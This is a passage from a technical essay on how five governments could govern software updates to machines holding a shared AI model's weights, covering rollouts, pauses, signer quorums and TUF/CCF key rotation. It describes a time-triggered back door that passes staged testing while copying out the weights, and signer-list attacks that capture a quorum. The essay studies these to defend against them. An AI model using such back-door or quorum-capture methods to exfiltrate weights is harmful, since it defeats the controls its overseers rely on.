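Someone who plants a back door can choose when it acts. Suppose version 5 copies out the weights whenever a request contains a certain 128-bit number. A trillion random requests would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of including that number. Version 5 would pass every stage with a perfect record, even if each stage lasted ten times as long. The back door could also wait until a date after the rollout, or act only on machines that hold the real weights.

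CrowdStrike's fault behaved like this by accident. It was in the released program for 142 days before a data file made the program look for the missing value. An attacker who understood such a fault could have prepared that file in advance.

Installing an update in stages also does little to prevent a leak. While only ten machines run version 5, a fault that crashes them can disable at most 1 per cent of the system, but a few machines are enough to copy the whole model. Reading the source code therefore remains the main defence against a deliberate back door.

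Running the old version alongside the new one can help reveal whether anyone has exploited a flaw in the new one. Avalanche's *DeletegateCall Incident Overview* describes a security hole in three releases of the software for Avalanche, a blockchain. Some computers still ran the version from before the hole appeared, so exploiting it would have made them compute different results from the computers running the flawed releases. Avalanche's monitoring would have detected the disagreement but found none, which the developers took as strong evidence that nobody had exploited the hole.

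The members could go further and keep version 4's vote counter running for a few months after the upgrade, and allow a copy only if both counters approve it. The secret number would then open version 5's lock but not version 4's. Running both counters would not stop a back door that bypasses them, such as one in the program that runs the model. It would also work only for rules that the two versions share.

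### Who may stop, resume or reverse

Any one member should be able to pause a rollout. A fault may appear first in one member's records, as it did on the Internet Computer, and a needless pause does much less harm than a fault that reaches every site.

To pause the update, D signs an order and sends it to the copies of the key service, which then stop confirming new stages. Once D's own copy and one other have the order, at most three copies can still confirm, which is too few to open a stage at any site. A could disconnect its copy to avoid receiving the order, but a disconnected copy cannot confirm anything. This avoids the earlier problem that a machine cannot check that nobody has objected.

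Members could abuse the power to pause, and without a time limit it would amount to a veto. A reasonable limit is one seven-day pause per member for each release. If all five members paused in turn, the new rules would start on 24 May instead of 19 April, still three weeks before version 5 expires. Much longer pauses would be hard to fit within a three-month lifetime.

A member might also pause an installation to protect a flaw that it is exploiting, so four members should be able to lift a pause immediately. The hostile member could then keep the pause in force only if another member helped it or was absent.

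After seven days the rollout should resume automatically unless a second member has joined the pause. Two members could have blocked version 5 by refusing to sign it, so letting two of them pause its rollout gives them little new power. They could not pause it indefinitely, because version 4 leaves the allow-list on 19 April unless three members extend it.

Reversing the update should need the full quorum of four. Otherwise two members who benefited from version 4's flaws could bring them back. Machines that have installed version 5 also reject lower version numbers, so the members would have to reissue the old code as version 6 with a new manifest. This is hardly necessary while only ten machines run version 5, because the members can remove version 5 from the allow-list and leave those machines idle until a corrected version is ready. Once several sites have changed over, the members would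 need version 6 quickly.

Voting slows a reversal. When the Internet Computer failed in March 2024, engineers decided at 12:00 UTC to go back to the old version. The network had voted and carried out the change by 12:56, and service returned at 13:36. DFINITY listed the slow reversal among its lessons, and five governments would probably take days. They could prepare by building and inspecting version 6 beforehand and signing it only in an emergency. This is safer than signing it in advance, because anyone who got hold of the signed file could restore version 4's flaws.

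Cloudflare's December outage shows that a stop order can itself do damage. The pause should therefore only prevent more machines from starting version 5 and leave the running ones alone. The members should test it on the dummy machines for every release. They should also rehearse it, because during Cloudflare's outages the company's own security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since created backup access to 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 people.

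### When rivals install at different times

CrowdStrike's remedy of letting customers choose when to update would create a loophole in a system shared by rivals. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could quietly delay an update until the others had installed it, and then be the only one able to break the new rules. They note that rollback protection makes this possible, because states that have updated cannot return to the old version.

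If installation were voluntary, each member would also have an innocent reason to wait for another to go first, since the first site suffers any faults and the others learn from them. Cloudflare starts with customers on its free plan, and DFINITY decided to move a subnet with critical services towards the end of the order, but no government will accept that its site matters least. The members could draw lots for the order after signing each release, so that nobody can write a fault knowing which site will install it first. They could also promise to share the loss. If a site with 200 machines failed, the other four could replace it by each doing a quarter more work.

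Under gradual activation, a new rule applies to each machine as soon as that machine installs the update. Suppose version 5 bans a kind of retraining and A's site is the last to update. Most of A's machines could continue the retraining for 12 days after the first site had to stop, and for longer if A invented a technical problem. The other members would see from A's attestation reports that those machines still ran version 4, but they could not easily tell a real problem from an excuse.

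Under common activation, the machines install the new code in advance and the new rules start everywhere at the same moment. The Stellar blockchain works this way. *Yardstick, Protocol 26 Upgrade (Mainnet Vote May 6, 2026)* (Rice, 2026) tells operators to install the software beforehand and set their machines to vote for the change at 17:00 UTC on 6 May. The Internet Computer combines the two approaches. It upgrades one subnet after another, but all the machines within a subnet change over at the same point in their shared record, because they have to agree on every result. According to the Internet Computer Wiki, a subnet could get stuck if some of its honest machines ran the wrong version. The five copies of the key service would need to change over together in the same way.

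Starting an update on every machine at the same time exposes them all to untried behaviour. Stellar's network adopted a new version on 3 September 2025. On 9 October, Stellar Development Foundation's *Addressing state archival inconsistencies* (2025) reported a bug in one of the version's new features, which had been restoring outdated records. The bug had been live across the network for five weeks.

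The five members can reduce this risk by testing the new rules before they take effect. Engineers can set the clocks on the dummy machines forward to 19 April. On the working machines, version 5 can check every request against the new ban without enforcing it, and record each case in which the old and new rules give different results. The stage with 100 machines would then provide 700 machine-days of evidence about the ban before it took effect.

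It is therefore better for rivals to install the code in stages but start the rules together. To enforce the common start, every licence for version 4 should end by noon on 19 April. Any machines A had held back would then lose the key when the ban began elsewhere. If a pause delayed the rollout, the three members who extended version 4 could postpone the start of the ban in the same document.

If an update is postponed, an operator could withhold the notice from its own machines. For a ban this does little harm, since those machines would only be bound earlier than the others. But if version 5 allowed a kind of retraining that version 4 had forbidden, the operator could hide the postponement and start retraining on the original date. New permissions should therefore take effect on a machine only when it receives a start order with four signatures.

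## Changing the signers and the approval rule

The machines check each update against the members' public keys and the quorum, which are stored in protected memory. The most dangerous update is one that rewrites those entries, because the people who wrote it can make themselves the quorum and then approve any later update without a back door. The members cannot ban all such updates, because they need to change the entries when keys get lost or governments join or leave. Petrie and Aarne expect updates to FlexHEG devices to change who approves later updates and how many votes each type needs.

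### The signer-list attack

Suppose the members let any three of the five change the list of public keys, which they treat as an administrative matter because signing devices wear out. Approving new code or copying the weights still takes four votes. A, B and C want the weights, and D and E refuse.

1. A, B and C add a sixth key to the list under the name of F, a friendly state that has agreed to lend its name. A holds the private key.
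2. A, B and C sign version 6, which lets A copy the weights without a vote. A signs again as F. The machines count four valid signatures from four names and install it.

If two members could edit the list of signers, they could add two keys of their own and reach the four votes needed to approve an update. A single member could do the same by adding three. Under the weakest-path bound, every change to the list therefore needs four votes. This includes replacing a member's worn-out key, because a machine cannot verify who holds the new one.

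A few members can also take control by removing others. If the rule requires a strict majority of current members instead of a fixed number, A, B and C can expel D and then E. A majority of the remaining three is two, so A and B can then expel C and approve whatever they like. The list should therefore always include a fixed quorum, which does not fall automatically when a member leaves.

### Root rotation in TUF

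The Update Framework (TUF) keeps the keys and quorums in the root file, so changing the signers means publishing a new version of that file. A quorum of the old keys must sign the new version to authorise the change. A quorum of the new keys must also sign it, to show that the new signers can reach their own quorum. TUF also specifies how a machine that holds the old version handles the new one.

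1. It asks for version 2 and stops the download if the file exceeds a size limit.
2. It counts the signatures against the keys and quorum in version 1, and again against those in version 2. If either count falls short, it discards the file and reports the failure.
3. It checks that the version number is exactly one higher than its own.
4. It stores version 2 and from then on trusts only the keys listed there.
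5. It repeats these steps for versions 3, 4 and so on until it finds no newer file.
6. It checks the expiry date of the last file. If that date has passed, it stops, because someone may be hiding a newer version.

A machine that spent two years in storage while the members changed their keys three times cannot check version 4 of the root file directly, because it may not have any of the keys needed to verify its signatures. It has to go through versions 2 and 3 first, so the publisher must keep every old root file available. Those versions may have expired long ago, so only the newest version's expiry date matters.

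A machine that has not updated its root file still accepts discarded keys. Someone who collected four of the version 1 keys from retired officials could sign a false version 2 and get a stored machine to follow a separate chain of root files. The key service should therefore send the decryption key only to machines that hold the newest root file.

A site's operator could also withhold a new root file to keep the old signers in power. In TUF this works until the old file expires, which would be March 2028 for the sample file shown earlier. The operating licences could shorten the delay to weeks if each one named the oldest root file a machine may use.

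### From 4 of 5 to 5 of 7

If F and G join and the members agree on a quorum of 5 of 7, version 2 of the root file needs four signatures from members A through E and five from members A through G.

| Who signs version 2 | Signatures from the old list (4 needed) | Signatures from the new list (5 needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 4 | Rejected |
| A, B, C, F, G | 3 | 5 | Rejected |
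| A, B, C, D, F | 4 | 5 | Accepted |
| A, B, C, D, E | 5 | 5 | Accepted |

In the last row, neither F nor G has signed anything. The machines would accept the list even if someone had mistyped F's key or entered a key that A holds. The members should require every new key to sign the file that introduces it, and should confirm each key with the new government in person.

Similarly, according to Microsoft's *Adding New Members*, a new CCF member cannot vote until it has signed a digest of the service's current state, which gives it a chance to inspect the constitution and the trusted machines first. F and G would want the same chance, because they will share responsibility for software they did not write.

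Choosing a 5-of-7 rule also changes the balance among the original members. The figures below use the earlier assumptions about capture and missing signatures.

| Quorum | Bad update passes | Good update fails | Members needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 (before) | 0.003% | 8.1% | 2 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.019% | 0.27% | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00001% | 15% | 2 |

Leaving the quorum at four would make a bad update more than six times as likely to pass as before. A quorum of five is safer than the old rule, as the earlier comparison showed, but D and E could no longer block an update together. If F and G always vote with A, A would need the votes of only two other members, rather than three as before. D and E may therefore insist on a quorum of six, although more updates would then fail, or on a say in who joins.

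The copies of the key service need to be changed more slowly. *IA-CCF* (2021), a research design for shared ledgers, lets members add or remove at most f of the machines that keep the ledger in one change, where f is the number of machines that may misbehave. This limit keeps the change from stalling the service. With five copies and a quorum of four, f is one, so F's copy should join and catch up before G's joins.

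### Replacing the constitution in CCF

CCF's constitution contains the rule for counting votes, and members replace the constitution by voting under the current one. In the sample constitution that Chamayou (2019) committed to CCF's code, a majority could pass ordinary proposals, such as adding a member, but changing the constitution required the consent of every active member.

A majority could have got around that protection in two ways. The script required unanimity only for direct writes to two "sensitive" tables, so a majority could have avoided the requirement by approving new code for the machines. The script also counted only active members, so any majority able to deactivate the others would have become unanimous.

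Later samples dropped the distinction. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes a default constitution that accepts proposals by strict majority, including proposals to replace the constitution itself. It warns that errors in such proposals, "deliberate or otherwise", could do damage, and advises members to read them carefully.

Microsoft's online documentation in January 2026 included the voting code of two samples, and neither has a stricter approval rule for a new constitution than for other proposals. One sample lets any member veto a proposal by voting against it. But it accepts a proposal as soon as more than half of the members have voted for it and nobody has voted against, so if A, B and C vote for a proposal within a minute of each other, D's veto comes too late. A waiting period before the count would fix this.

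These are only samples, and a consortium can write a script with a different threshold for each kind of proposal. Five governments would need to require four votes for every proposal that could lead to a change in the voting rule, including proposals to add members, change the code or amend the constitution. They could easily overlook the recovery threshold, which is the number of members who must supply key shares to restore a failed service's private records. Microsoft lets members change this number by the usual vote, and they can set it as low as one.

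### Stolen and lost keys

If a thief steals E's release key, the members can replace it with a new root file. They can also replace a single stolen root key. If the stolen key is E's, E still has its own copy and can sign for the replacement, so any four of the five members can approve it. If E has lost its root key, the other four must all sign. On the earlier assumptions, at least one of them would be unavailable 34 per cent of the time. If a second member lost its root key before they had replaced the first, three signers would remain, too few to replace either key.

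Each member could instead replace its own key. *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposal to extend TUF, would let key holders do this by signing the new keys with a quorum of the old ones. But with one key per member, a thief who had E's key could replace it first and lock E out. Five governments will replace few keys, so they can vote on each replacement.

A key kept in a safe can stop working without anyone noticing. *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction* (Xu, 2023), a post to TUF's mailing list, raised the problem of root keys falling into the wrong hands. Justin Cappos, whose earlier research led to TUF, replied that most organisations have about five root keys and need two or three to sign. They keep the keys in hardware and use them about every six months, mostly to make sure that none is lost. A 4-of-5 system can lose only one key and still reach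 its threshold, so its members should test their keys at least as often.

Key holders can also stop responding. *Resetting the Community Council (CC)?*, a forum thread about the cryptocurrency Grin, summarises a May 2025 meeting where attendees complained that the holders of a shared 4-of-6 wallet were not answering messages. The attendees proposed a new wallet that would need only three of six signatures. Moving the old wallet's money would still take four of its holders, so a group has to make this kind of change while it can still meet the old threshold.

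### Members that leave

When E leaves, the others sign a root file without E's key, but E still has the private key. *IA-CCF* advises removed members to delete their private keys. The other members cannot check that E has done this and have to rely on the machines to reject E's key.

E's site is a bigger problem than its signing key, because it has 200 machines, an encrypted copy of the weights and, in the running machines, the decryption key. If the members expel E, they should stop its licences and take its chips off the key service's register before announcing the expulsion. Even if the others changed the decryption key, E could keep the old disks for years, until someone found a way to extract keys from that generation of chips. The agreement should require a departing member to destroy its disks in front of the others' inspectors, though an expelled government might refuse to let them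 in.

After E leaves, the remaining four members also need a new quorum. Under 4 of 4, a good update would fail 34 per cent of the time. Under 3 of 4, it would fail 5 per cent of the time, but a bad update would pass 0.05 per cent of the time, sixteen times as often as under 4 of 5. A 3 of 4 quorum would also let three members rewrite the copying rule, so E's departure would weaken that rule even if nobody had proposed changing it.

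Expelling E takes the votes of all the other members, so one ally is enough to protect it. Other systems make removal easier. Cardano's *Constitutional Committee* describes a group of signers on the Cardano blockchain. Two other bodies choose its members and set its quorum, and after a vote of no confidence the threshold for one of those bodies drops from 67 per cent to 60. The five governments have no such bodies above them, so they would do better to agree on grounds for removal in advance. Rootstock's *PowPeg member updates* describes a written protocol for when its group of nine signers may, or must, add or remove one. For the five governments, the grounds for removal might include failing two key tests in a row or turning away inspectors.

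### A government in dispute

After a coup or a contested election, two groups may both claim to be D's government. The machines will accept signatures from whichever group has D's signing device. The other members could replace D's key, but they would then be choosing between the claimants, and they may disagree about which to recognise.

States and their institutions often put off choosing between rival governments. After the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, the UN General Assembly deferred a decision on the country's credentials, and the ambassador of the overthrown government kept the seat. The Bank of England held Venezuela's gold for years while two rival boards of the country's central bank fought over it in the English courts. The members could do the same by removing D's key until the dispute ends. They should keep the quorum at four until then, even though updates would need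 approval from every remaining member. If the quorum fell automatically, three members could declare a dispute to lower it.

### When no quorum is left

TUF cannot recover on its own once attackers hold a quorum of root keys. Its specification calls for replacing the keys through some other channel, but says that attackers have probably installed malware by then and that safe recovery is nearly impossible. Xu pointed out that if a hacker signs a false version 4 of a car maker's root file, the cars will reject the genuine version 4 and every later one, and the maker must recall all the cars. He proposed wiping the cars' root files and starting again from version 1. Cappos objected that the earliest keys may since have been found to be weak or exposed, and that anyone with a quorum of them could then take over every car.

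If signers lose too many keys to form a quorum, the system can no longer be changed, although the loss gives no intruder access. The manual *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, by the software company Foundries.io, warns customers that if they lose the file containing their root key, they can never change their TUF keys again and will be unable to deliver updates once the root file expires. CCF also loses both governance and disaster recovery if enough members lose their keys.

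A recall is more practical for 1,000 machines at five sites than for millions of cars. But it gives the people who carry it out their own way to update the machines. If inspectors from three members can load a new root file by hand, those three members can in effect approve any change, even if the official quorum is higher.

The members could instead prepare for the loss of the system by splitting a copy of the decryption key into five shares, any four of which can rebuild it, as CCF does to protect its records. They would store the shares in vaults, away from the signing keys. Four members can already approve a copy of the weights, so this would not make the weights easier to obtain. If the system and two shares were lost, the model would be gone for good, but the members may prefer that risk to making the weights easier to obtain. They should also explicitly set the number of shares needed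 for recovery, because CCF by default requires every founding member's share, so losing one would prevent recovery. A recovered CCF service gets a new identity, so its users can see that the old one failed.

If the quorum dropped to three after the members had signed nothing for a year, A, B and C could gain control by refusing to sign for that long.

### Whether the amendment rule should bind itself

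If four members can change any rule, they can also change how many members must approve a change. Many constitutions work this way. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, lets its developers amend its constitution by a 3:1 majority, including the clause that sets that majority. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) describes a rule that spreads the power more widely. A new constitution needs 67 per cent of the votes of elected delegates, 51 per cent of the votes of the operators who run the network, and the approval of the constitutional committee.

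Requiring all five members to approve changes to the signers or the quorum would be stricter, but a lost key could then never be replaced, as with any 5-of-5 rule. Four members could also approve an update that removes the requirement, just as they could remove a ratchet.

Philosophers have asked whether a rule can change itself. In 1969 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that an amendment rule cannot authorise a successor that contradicts it, because the new rule would draw its validity from the rule it rejects. He thought a deeper norm must require people to obey the named authority until it names a successor, and then to obey the successor. The American philosopher Peter Suber answered in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that legal systems do change their amendment rules, and that the changes are valid because people accept them.

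Machines running TUF avoid the contradiction because they trust only one list at a time. The program that moves them from one root file to the next works much like Ross's deeper norm. Suber's answer applies when no quorum is left, because no key can then authorise the repair and a new list is valid only if the governments accept it.

### Fixing rules in hardware

The members could bind themselves by putting the program that checks root files into memory that no update can change. Any mistake in that program would be permanent. If it required at least four signers and two of the five members left, the remaining three could never approve another update. If it accepted only one type of signature, the members could not replace that type after a quantum computer had broken it.

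It is therefore safest to fix as little as possible in the hardware. The best rule to fix is that a quorum of the old signers must approve the new ones, with the names, numbers and signature types left in the root file. Even this rule would last only as long as the machines. When the chips wear out, the members have to move the weights to new chips, and four members can approve that copy. Those four can choose hardware without the rule.
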